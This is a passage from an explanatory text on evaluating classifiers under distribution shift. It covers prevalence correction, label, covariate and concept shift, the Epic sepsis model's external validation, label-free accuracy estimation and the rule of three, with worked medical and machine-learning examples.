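| Measure | Validation study (49% malignant) | Hypothetical clinic (5% malignant) |
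|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Specificity | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 79.4% | 65.9% |
| PPV | 71.6% | 12.3% |
| NPV | 93.7% | 99.6% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| MCC | 0.63 | 0.27 |

The right-hand column shows hypothetical results, calculated by assuming that ADNEX keeps its error rates from the validation study.

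With those error rates, accuracy must lie between 64.3%, if every tumour is benign, and 95.4%, if every tumour is malignant. A clinic that measured 66% would have no reason to think that ADNEX had got worse, but prevalence could not explain a result of 55% on a large sample. Flores and colleagues warn that comparing accuracy between samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful. To compare two sites, a tester should calculate both accuracies at the same prevalence, using each site's own sensitivity and specificity.

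In an example of the accuracy paradox, a rule that flagged nobody would be more accurate than ADNEX at the clinic (95%), but its net benefit at the 10% threshold would be zero, compared with 0.010 for ADNEX.

### Estimating the new prevalence without diagnoses

The clinic may not know its prevalence, but a confusion matrix from elsewhere can help it find out. The share of women whom the model flags is

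share flagged = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × FPR,

and solving for the prevalence gives

π = (share flagged − FPR)/(sensitivity − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) because the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. If ADNEX flags 40% of the women at a clinic, the estimated prevalence is (0.40 − 0.357)/(0.954 − 0.357), or about 7%.

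The estimate can be very imprecise. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) gives a variance formula that includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. With 1000 women at the clinic, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the prevalence could be anywhere from zero to 16%. Most of this uncertainty comes from ADNEX's specificity, which the validation study measured on 460 benign tumours, so even an unlimited number of women at the clinic would only reduce the standard error to 3.5 points. In a real example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in an East African survey (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, largely because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people.

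The formula can also return impossible values. With ADNEX's error rates, the share flagged has to be between 35.7% and 95.4%, so the formula would give a prevalence of −9% for a clinic where ADNEX flagged 30%. In a small sample that might be due to chance, but in a large one it means that the old error rates don't apply at the clinic. A plausible estimate doesn't show that they do apply.

Lipton and colleagues extend the method to any number of classes. Suppose the invented model from earlier labels 70.5% of tumours at a new hospital as benign, 9.25% as borderline and 20.25% as invasive. Each of these shares is a weighted sum of the three unknown true class shares, with weights from the confusion matrix. Solving the three equations gives 50% benign, 30% borderline and 20% invasive, so there are far more borderline tumours than the model labelled as borderline.

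The method requires label shift, an invertible confusion matrix, and old data that include every class found at the new hospital. The matrix would not be invertible if, for example, the model gave benign and borderline tumours the same mix of labels, and many combinations of class shares would then fit the equations equally well. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a "soft" version that uses the model's probabilities instead of its labels, which can work even when the matrix of labels is not invertible.

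### Adjusting the probabilities

A model that was calibrated at the old prevalence π will be miscalibrated at a new prevalence π′. Under label shift, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)]/[π/(1 − π)].

The odds shrink by a factor of 18 between the ADNEX study and the clinic with 5% prevalence. A calibrated estimate of 50% becomes 5.3%, and an estimate of 10% becomes 0.6%. Doctors at the clinic who want to operate at a risk of 10% should use a threshold of about 67% on the old scale. If they applied the 10% threshold to the old estimates, they would operate on some women with a risk below 1%.

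The adjustment doesn't change AUROC. It also doesn't correct estimates that were already wrong, so someone would have to recalibrate ADNEX before applying the formula.

### When the error rates change as well

If a local clinic sees women with cancer earlier than a specialist hospital does, their tumours may be smaller and harder to recognise, so sensitivity falls along with prevalence. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, notes that systematic reviews of diagnostic models have found that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, which doctors call the spectrum effect. This variation is evidence that pure label shift is often only an approximation.

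When a language model grades another model's answers, its errors can distort the measured accuracy. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model answers half of the questions correctly, the grader will accept 60% of its answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan-Gladen formula, which corrects the 60% to the true 50%. They show that the formula remains unbiased when the share of correct answers changes, provided that the grader's error rates stay the same and are known accurately. Several other corrections don't have this property.

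Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a case where the error rates changed. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen when Mistral Large graded the answers. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. With a second grader, the corrected scores also put Gemma behind, by 22 points.

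Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large's Youden index (sensitivity − FPR) was 0.09 for Gemma, barely better than chance, and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this index, so when the index is small, a slight mismatch in the error rates causes a large error in the estimate. Measuring the grader's error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A tester with a grader this poor would do better to have people label more answers.

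### A change in the mix of cases

Covariate shift changes which inputs are common but not the risk for each input. It can change sensitivity, which is an average over different kinds of positive cases, as with nnU-Net's large and small brain lesions. Suppose a model catches 99% of cancers that are easy to recognise and 60% of those that are hard. If 80% of the cancers are easy, its sensitivity is

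0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 91%.

If only 20% are easy, it is 68%.

A tester who has recorded results for each kind of case can calculate the 68% in advance by weighting each result by that kind's share of cases at the new site. The same method works for specificity, accuracy and AUROC. But the weighted figure depends heavily on cases that were rare in the test set. With 80 easy and 20 hard cancers in the test set, the sensitivity of 91% has a standard error of about 2 points, and the predicted 68% has one of about 9 points. If the test set contains no hard cancers, this method can't predict sensitivity at a site that has them.

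AUROC also depends on the mix of cases, an effect that medical researchers call case mix. In an invented example, a model predicts every patient's risk exactly. Half of hospital A's patients have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 90%, while at hospital B the risks are 40% and 60%, again in equal numbers. Half of the patients at each hospital have the disease. At hospital A, 90% of the positive cases have the higher score and 90% of the negative cases have the lower one. The positive case scores higher in 81% of positive-negative pairs and ties in 18%, and ties count as half, so AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The same calculation for hospital B gives 0.60.

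A model's AUROC can fall from 0.90 to 0.60 while every probability it gives remains correct. Van Amsterdam concludes that a change in AUROC may be no reason to refit a model. The decline still matters to the doctors at hospital B, who would misclassify 40% of their patients at a threshold of 50%. Retraining the model on the same inputs couldn't separate their patients any better, so they need more informative inputs.

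A model stays calibrated under covariate shift under stricter conditions than the usual definition of calibration implies. Van Amsterdam's theorem requires the model to be strongly calibrated and the new inputs to be of kinds that occurred in the old data. Strong calibration is practically unachievable, so some loss of calibration is likely.

### Choosing between the two corrections

The correction for label shift gives wrong results under covariate shift, and vice versa. Suppose 1% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia and a model correctly estimates a 5% risk for those with a cough. Then the clinic starts to see more coughing patients. If the cause is an outbreak that raises the prevalence to 10%, label shift is the better assumption, and the risk for a coughing patient rises to 37%. If the cause is that a nearby practice has started sending over its coughing patients, who have the same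 risk as the clinic's own, the change is a covariate shift and the estimate should stay at 5%. The clinic can't tell which has happened from the number of coughing patients alone.

Van Amsterdam suggests choosing between AUROC and calibration by the direction of cause and effect. A disease causes its symptoms, so a model that diagnoses from symptoms should keep its AUROC but lose its calibration when the mix of patients changes. Age and cholesterol help cause later heart attacks, so a model that predicts heart attacks from them should keep its calibration while its AUROC changes.

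To test this, van Amsterdam used a published review of models for cardiovascular disease, with 1170 external validations of 342 models. The relative change in AUROC had about eight times as much variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1). This fits the theory, but only 16 validations were of diagnostic models, and the review had no usable figures on calibration. Many diagnostic models also use risk factors such as age, which the disease doesn't cause, so neither correction is exact for them.

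Under this theory, if a model keeps both its AUROC and its calibration at a new hospital, the patients there are probably much like the old ones. If its calibration changes but its AUROC doesn't, the prevalence has probably changed. Van Amsterdam regards the second result as stronger evidence of robustness, because the model has been tested under a real change. The reasoning seems sound as a rule of thumb, although van Amsterdam also describes changes in the inputs whose effects on AUROC happen to cancel out.

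### Scores that drift

A new scanner or a software update can change a model's scores even when the patients stay the same. Suppose such a change halves every score in the earlier eight-case example. The order of the cases is the same, so AUROC is still 0.81. But the highest score is now 0.45, so at a threshold of 0.5 the model flags nobody and its sensitivity drops from 75% to zero.

Halving the scores breaks the assumptions behind both corrections. A score of 0.4, which used to belong to a negative case, now belongs to a positive one, so the relation between the model's inputs and the answers has changed. In this extreme case, monitoring would reveal the problem without any labels, because the share flagged falls from 50% to zero and the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a prevalence of −50%. A milder drift is harder to notice. If every score falls by a fifth instead, the model flags three of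 the eight cases. Half of the cases are still positive, but the formula gives a prevalence of 25%, which looks like an ordinary decline in the disease.

If the testers know that the mix of cases hasn't changed, they can compare the old and new scores, see that the scores have halved, and move the threshold to 0.25, which restores the old sensitivity and specificity. This works only if the drift changes all scores by the same rule. If the new scanner handled only the cases that used to score 0.9 and 0.2, halving those two scores would change the order of the cases and lower AUROC to 0.75.

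For *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) built a monitor that reads a robot-control model's internal activations and scores each step for signs of imminent failure. The monitor's AUROC was 0.97 on failed runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the camera image, but 0.69 on failed runs with a shifted image. The robot never failed with altered colours, so there were no positive cases and AUROC was undefined. The threshold was a problem even on normal images, where the monitor raised 3.3 warnings per run. The 0.97 is probably too high, because the runs used to fit and test the monitor shared the same tasks and starting positions.

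### A change in the right answers

Concept shift is the hardest case because old labels can't reveal it. Suppose pathologists change the criteria for malignancy, so that 60 of the 460 benign tumours in the ADNEX study now count as malignant. The effect on the metrics depends on whether ADNEX had flagged those 60.

| | Old definition | ADNEX had flagged all 60 | ADNEX had flagged none of the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
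| Women flagged | 578 | 578 | 578 |
| Accuracy on the old labels | 79.4% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy on the new labels | 79.4% | 86.1% | 72.7% |
| Sensitivity on the new labels | 95.4% | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| PPV on the new labels | 71.6% | 82.0% | 71.6% |

The inputs, ADNEX's scores and the old labels are identical in all three columns, so any metric calculated from them has the same value in all three. Yet performance has improved in one column and declined in another. Lipton and colleagues make the general point that a model cannot be corrected without new labels unless one assumes something about how the data have changed.

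Whether the clinic detects the change also depends on which women it gets new labels for. If it operates only on flagged women, it gets pathology results only for them, and their PPV is still 71.6% in the right-hand column. All 60 extra cancers are among the unflagged women, of whom 25% now have cancer, up from 6%. Following up a random sample of 50 unflagged women would find about 13 cancers instead of the expected three. A random sample of 100 from all the women would be less useful, because the standard error of its accuracy is about 4 points and accuracy has dropped by only 7 points.

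The table below classifies results from an old test set under each type of shift on its own. "Correctable" means a tester can calculate the new value without new labels, given the information in brackets. "Uninformative" means a tester needs new labels to find out whether the old value still holds. Real changes often combine several shifts, in which case a metric is only as dependable as its worst entry for those shifts.

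| Metric | Label shift | Covariate shift | All scores rescaled alike | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, specificity, balanced accuracy | Unchanged | Correctable (new mix of cases) | Correctable (size of the drift) | Uninformative |
| Accuracy, PPV, NPV, F1, MCC | Correctable (new prevalence) | Correctable (new mix of cases) | Correctable (size of the drift) | Uninformative |
| ROC curve and AUROC | Unchanged | Correctable (new mix of cases) | Unchanged | Uninformative |
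| Precision-recall curve and AUPRC | Correctable (new prevalence) | Correctable (new mix of cases) | Unchanged | Uninformative |
| Calibration | Correctable (new prevalence) | Unchanged if right for every input | Correctable (size of the drift) | Uninformative |

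## Whether test performance predicts performance on new data

People who trust a model because of its test results usually rely on an argument like this one:

1. The model is very accurate on in-distribution test data.
2. Models that are more accurate in-distribution are also more accurate out-of-distribution.
3. So the model will be accurate on new data.

The argument matters most when nobody has labels from the new setting, because with labels the tester could measure performance there directly. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because it is about how well one model will perform, while the premise about other models is only about how they rank. If one model falls from 95% to 60% on new data and another from 90% to 50%, their ranking stays the same, but a hospital might not want either. Rankings also sometimes change on new data.

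### Accuracy on the line

The first evidence that accuracies on old and new test sets rise together came from two popular image collections, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. Researchers had compared models on the same test images for years, so they might have tuned their models to the quirks of those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet. If tuning had caused the drop, part of each improvement on the old images should have disappeared on the new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than one point on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. The drop is still a warning, because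 they were trying to reproduce the original conditions.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern under larger changes. They trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to modern neural networks, and measured each model's accuracy on in-distribution data and on new data. They converted both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. When they plotted the converted accuracy on new data against the converted in-distribution accuracy, the models often lay close to a straight line.

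| Training data | New data | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A repeat of its test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Its test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | A repeat of its test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in other places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
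| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in other places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data usually moved it along the line, not away from it.

Miller and colleagues explain how such a line can arise with a simple model of two classes. The inputs have d features, which are normally distributed with standard deviation σ around a centre μ for one class and −μ for the other. A linear classifier multiplies the features by weights θ, scaled to length 1, and uses the sign of the total as the label. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ). In the new data, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ becomes γσ. Then

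Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ).

In many dimensions, a random direction Δ is almost perpendicular to any weights θ chosen beforehand. With 10,000 features, θ·Δ is typically about 0.01, so the last term is close to zero and all classifiers lie close to a line with slope α/γ.

Miller and colleagues used a slope of 0.7 in a simulation. With that slope, a model with 95% accuracy on the old data has 87.5% on the new data, and one with 99% has 94.8%. A gain of four points becomes a gain of seven, as in the ImageNet replication. With a slope of 0.2, the same models would have accuracies of only 63% and 68% on the new data, even though the correlation would be just as strong. A strong correlation therefore isn't enough to predict how far accuracy will fall. Finding the slope requires testing several models on labelled data from the new setting. A company that has done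 so can predict another model's accuracy quite well, but a hospital without labels can't use this method.

The derivation also assumes that the direction of the shift does not depend on the classifier. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to the CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, as their theory requires. Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models look for breast cancer, is the most important exception for medicine. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital.

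### When more accurate models do worse

A higher in-distribution score can even predict worse performance on new data. Suppose several models classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and differ only in how often they rely on the background instead of the bird's shape. Shape gives the right answer 85% of the time in both old and new photographs, while the background gives the right answer in 95% of the old photographs but only 30% of the new ones. The models that rely on the background more often will score higher on the old photographs and lower on the new ones.

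| Share of photographs judged by background | Old accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Half | 90% | 57.5% |
| All | 95% | 30% |

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this kind of trade-off on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained only the last layer of each one 100 times, varying the seed and the number of passes through the training data. Within almost every network, longer training slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The trade-off was much clearer among another 24,000 classifiers that they trained with a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features.

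The choice of models can hide such a trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse pattern disappeared. The remaining models had similar in-distribution accuracy but widely varying accuracy at the new hospital, as an earlier study had reported. Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations on four of five other datasets. One of these consists of scientific abstracts from different periods. Another, Waterbirds, is artificial, and its designers deliberately reversed the link between birds and backgrounds.

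These experiments show that the trade-off occurs, but not how often developers will encounter it, because Teney and colleagues chose their methods to reveal it. The results still cast doubt on the common practice of keeping the version of a model with the best in-distribution score. On Camelyon17, a developer who did this would discard versions that work better at the new hospital.

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images. They selected the images so that the region of the world helped predict the label, then corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on new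 data. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when networks had not fitted all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early.

To fit a wrong label, a model has to use details that have nothing to do with the class. Suppose a linear model gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 10,000 irrelevant features, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Their combined contribution to the score has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. If the relevant features add 3 to the score of a positive case, the score falls below zero only about 0.1% of the time. But if each irrelevant feature shifts by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the score, the shifts are too small to notice individually but together lower the score by 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5. The average score of a positive case drops from 3 to −2, and the model gets 98% of positive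 cases wrong.

When labels are noisy, more training data can raise a model's in-distribution accuracy while lowering its accuracy on shifted data. This happened in a linear simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, which corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. That is an extreme level of noise, and in a separate experiment with coloured digits, the correlation between the two accuracies stayed positive when noise was low. The result is mainly a warning about models that have memorised badly labelled data.

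### Failures hidden inside the average

An overall positive correlation can also conceal groups of cases in which the more accurate models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find them. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which new examples each model got right. OODSelect then looks for a subset of a chosen size S on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

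correlation(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − sum of weights)².

λ controls the importance of the second term, which keeps the total weight close to S. The table gives the largest subsets that Salaudeen and colleagues found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Task | New examples | Subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
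| Toxic comments about other groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in another photograph collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Animals at another camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the new images and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000.

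A search for a low correlation will usually find one, even in noise. If two models make different mistakes, for example, a tester can make the less accurate one look better by selecting only the cases that it alone got right. Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by measuring the final correlations on models that were not used in the search. The correlation also stayed negative, though its strength changed, when the search and the final test used different families of networks. Random subsets had the same strong positive correlation as the full data. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect had not just selected hard or mislabelled cases.

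These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but the new models were tested on the same images the search had selected. The result would be stronger if someone described the subset, collected new images that fit the description and found the negative correlation again. The descriptions so far are weak. In the X-ray data, for example, the label for other pleural conditions applied to 68% of the subset, compared with 61% of all images. Using language models to describe the natural-image subsets gave inconsistent results. Salaudeen and colleagues call the subsets semantically coherent, but they have weaker evidence for this than for the subsets being large.

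A correlation also doesn't show how much worse the models with higher overall accuracy do on a subset of the data. Suppose model A gets 80% right on a subset that makes up 77% of the images and 40% on the rest, while model B gets 78% and 80%. B is better overall, at 78% against 71%, and only two points worse on the subset. If many models followed this pattern, the correlation between overall and subset accuracy could be strongly negative even though the differences on the subset were small. The finding is still a good reason not to assume that an overall trend holds for every kind of patient. Worst-group accuracy measures the problem more directly, but the tester needs groups that can be identified in advance.

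The pattern did not appear in vision-language models, which learn from images with text and which Salaudeen and colleagues tested without further training. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. This isn't evidence that the models are robust, because the distinction between old and new data hardly applies to them. Either they had not been specifically trained on the distribution of either set of images, or both sets may have been in their training data.

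### A sepsis alert in hospitals

Hospitals that rely on a developer's figures can overestimate how well a model will perform, as the Epic sepsis model shows. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, built the model to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 7% of those stays.

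At the threshold the hospital used, sensitivity was 33% and specificity was 83%. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Lower prevalence could explain the low PPV, but if only prevalence had changed (pure label shift), AUROC and sensitivity would have stayed the same. Part of the gap may come from the definition of sepsis, since Wong and colleagues used different criteria from Epic's. Even so, the developer's figures are a poor guide for hospitals, which need to know how well the model finds the patients their own doctors would call septic.

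Later studies found that the model's performance also depends on the hospital and on when predictions are made. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) reported AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.73. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reported an AUROC of 0.62 at Michigan. This fell below 0.5 without the predictions made after doctors had already recognised the sepsis, when an alert is of little use.

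Epic released a second version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. Local training removes one source of shift but gives each hospital a slightly different model, so neither Michigan's results for the old version nor another hospital's results for the new one can replace a local test.

### How performance changes over time

Even a model used in only one place has to handle new data over time. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared how quickly different kinds of model lose performance. They trained each model on all data up to a cutoff date, tested it on held-out data from the last training period and on every later period, and repeated this for many cutoffs. One task was to label the sex of people in 37,921 American school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013.

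| Model | Accuracy in the last training period | Average accuracy in later periods | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium convolutional network | 92.8% | 79% | 13.9 points |
| Small multilayer perceptron | 69.3% | 62% | 7.1 points |

A convolutional network detects local patterns anywhere in an image, whereas a multilayer perceptron has no built-in information about how pixels are arranged. Holzinger and Colletti argue that convolutional networks learn details, such as those of hairstyles, that distinguish men from women very well in one period but soon go out of date. They conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust afterwards.

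Their figures support this only if robustness means a small drop in accuracy. The convolutional network was still 17 points more accurate in later periods, so it was the better choice of the two. The perceptron also started with a smaller advantage over guessing, which gives about 50% accuracy on this task, and it lost 37% of that advantage, compared with 32% for the convolutional network. The convolutional network lost its lead as the gap between training and testing grew. The models' accuracies converged and some of the rankings reversed, until all of them were near chance.

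The result was similar for predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, where error grew fastest for the models that had started with the lowest error. But when the task was sorting scientific papers by subject, the four families of models the researchers trained started with almost the same AUROC (97% to 98%), and each lost about three points. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they did not match the models for size, and that the smallest versions often lost less accuracy, so size may explain part of the difference between kinds of model. Either way, a user can't calculate a model's future accuracy from its current accuracy, and someone who knew only that the convolutional network scored 92.8% could not have predicted whether it would lose three points or fourteen.

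### Estimating accuracy without labels

Hospitals often have many new scans that haven't been diagnosed yet, so they can't directly measure a model's accuracy on them. Several methods are meant to estimate accuracy from the model's outputs alone. The simplest uses the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen label. If the model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy.

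Neural networks are often overconfident, so other methods first compare a model's confidence with its accuracy on labelled data from the old hospital. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the old cases with an average confidence of 88%, and its average confidence on the new cases is 81%.

- **Average confidence** gives an estimate of 81%.
- **Difference of confidences** assumes that the model is still overconfident by 88 − 80 = 8 points, so the estimate is 81 − 8 = 73%.
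- **Thresholded confidence** picks a cutoff that 80% of the old cases exceed, to match the old accuracy. If the cutoff is 0.75 and 65% of the new cases exceed it, the estimate is 65%.

The three estimates differ by up to 16 points, though they all come from the same model and scans. The outputs aren't enough to determine which estimate is right, because each depends on an assumption about how confidence relates to accuracy at the new hospital.

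Another method uses agreement between models to estimate accuracy on new data without labels. On many shifts where accuracy on the new data rises linearly with accuracy on the original test, the rate at which pairs of models give the same answer follows nearly the same line. A tester can therefore fit the line to agreement rates, which require no labels, and use it to estimate a model's new accuracy from its original accuracy. The method fails when models make the same mistakes. For example, two bird classifiers that both rely on the background may agree on almost every new photograph and be wrong on most of them.

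All of these methods can fail because a model that is well calibrated on one dataset may not be on another. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example involving celebrity portraits. Most of the blond people in the training data are women, so models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently label blond men as not blond. In a group of mostly blond men, average confidence would stay high even though accuracy fell sharply.

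Yu and colleagues tested ten label-free methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies. A value of 1 means the method ranked the models perfectly, and a negative value means it tended to rank worse models above better ones. They called a method effective if the value was above 0.7.

| New data | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Effective methods out of 10 |
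|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial damage | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Repeat of the ImageNet test set | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Later satellite images | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Wildlife at other cameras | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Portraits of blond men | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | 1 |

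The methods worked best on artificial damage such as blur and noise, which earlier studies had used most often to test them. They did badly on the groups for which a misleading clue was strongest. The set of blond men has only 180 images, so each model's measured accuracy has a standard error of up to 3.7 points. Chance may therefore have changed some of the rankings, but it is less likely to explain correlations as low as −0.75. To check whether small groups are difficult in general, Yu and colleagues split another dataset by type of object. The methods ranked models reasonably well within each type, which suggests that the misleading clues caused the poor results.

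Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, report how far performance estimates are from the true values, which rank correlations don't show. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts confidence separately for each class a model predicts, because models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. It then averages several kinds of confidence score. They tested it on 197 shifts, most of them artificial damage to images and seven skin-lesion collections from other institutions.

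| Metric | Average error, best existing method | Average error, MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 points | 3.1 points |
| AUROC | 10.3 points | 8.1 points |
| F1 | 20.6 points | 14.8 points |
| Sensitivity | 19.4 points | 15.8 points |
| PPV | 27.3 points | 24.1 points |

MOVAL is an improvement, but only its accuracy estimates are precise enough for most decisions. If it estimated a sensitivity of 85% for a rare cancer, a true value of 70% would not be unusual. Any estimate made without labels depends on assumptions about the shift, so Li and colleagues recommend MOVAL mainly when the scanner or imaging protocol has changed. They warn against relying on it when the patients or the definition of the disease have changed. Under a severe shift, they advise checking the estimate on a small labelled sample.

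That sample may not need to be large. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, labelling 100 random cases gives an estimate that is off by about 3 points on average. This is about the same as MOVAL's average error, and labelling requires no assumption about calibration. For a true sensitivity of 80%, even five positive cases would give an average error of about 13 points, which is smaller than MOVAL's. But finding positive cases takes more labelling. At a prevalence of 5%, a clinic would have to label about 100 random cases to find five positives, and about 2,000 to find the 100 that would bring the average error down to 3 points.

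## Why examples alone say little about robustness

A clinic that labels 100 random cases learns something about its own patients. Developers often offer weaker evidence, such as a dozen impressive chatbot answers or a video of a robot clearing a table. These are demonstrations, which are successes that someone chose to show. The cases in a random sample are chosen without regard to their results, and a counterexample is a failure that contradicts a claim.

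People use both demonstrations and random samples to argue that a model is robust: it handled these examples, so it will cope with new conditions. That conclusion is safe only if several things are true:

1. Nobody picked the examples because the model got them right.
2. There are enough examples to rule out the failure rates that matter.
3. The examples cover the conditions in which people will use the model.
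4. The model treats similar inputs alike.
5. The model got the examples right by a method that also works elsewhere.

### Chosen successes have no failure rate

Suppose one chatbot answers 90% of difficult legal questions correctly and another answers 30%. If each developer tries 100 questions and publishes ten good answers, readers can't tell the chatbots apart, because both developers will almost certainly have ten to publish. If ten questions were drawn at random instead, the better chatbot would have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of getting them all right, and the worse one about six in a million (0.3^10). A perfect score would therefore be about 59,000 times as likely from the better chatbot.

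One success can show that a model is able to do a task, and can refute a sceptic who thought no model could. If a model proves an open conjecture and mathematicians can check the proof, its failed attempts don't make the proof less valid. But robustness concerns how often a model fails when conditions change, which one success doesn't show. Letting a sceptic choose the examples removes the bias towards successes but introduces a bias towards hard cases, so the failure rate still doesn't apply to ordinary use.

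### How many passes are enough

Suppose a model passes n independent random tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that a tester can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

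This is the rule of three, which also gave the limit on a fraud detector's false alarms. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit it to Hanley and recommend it for n above 30. Some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications, and Eypasch and colleagues wanted to remind surgeons that such a series does not mean the risk is zero.

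| Passes without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
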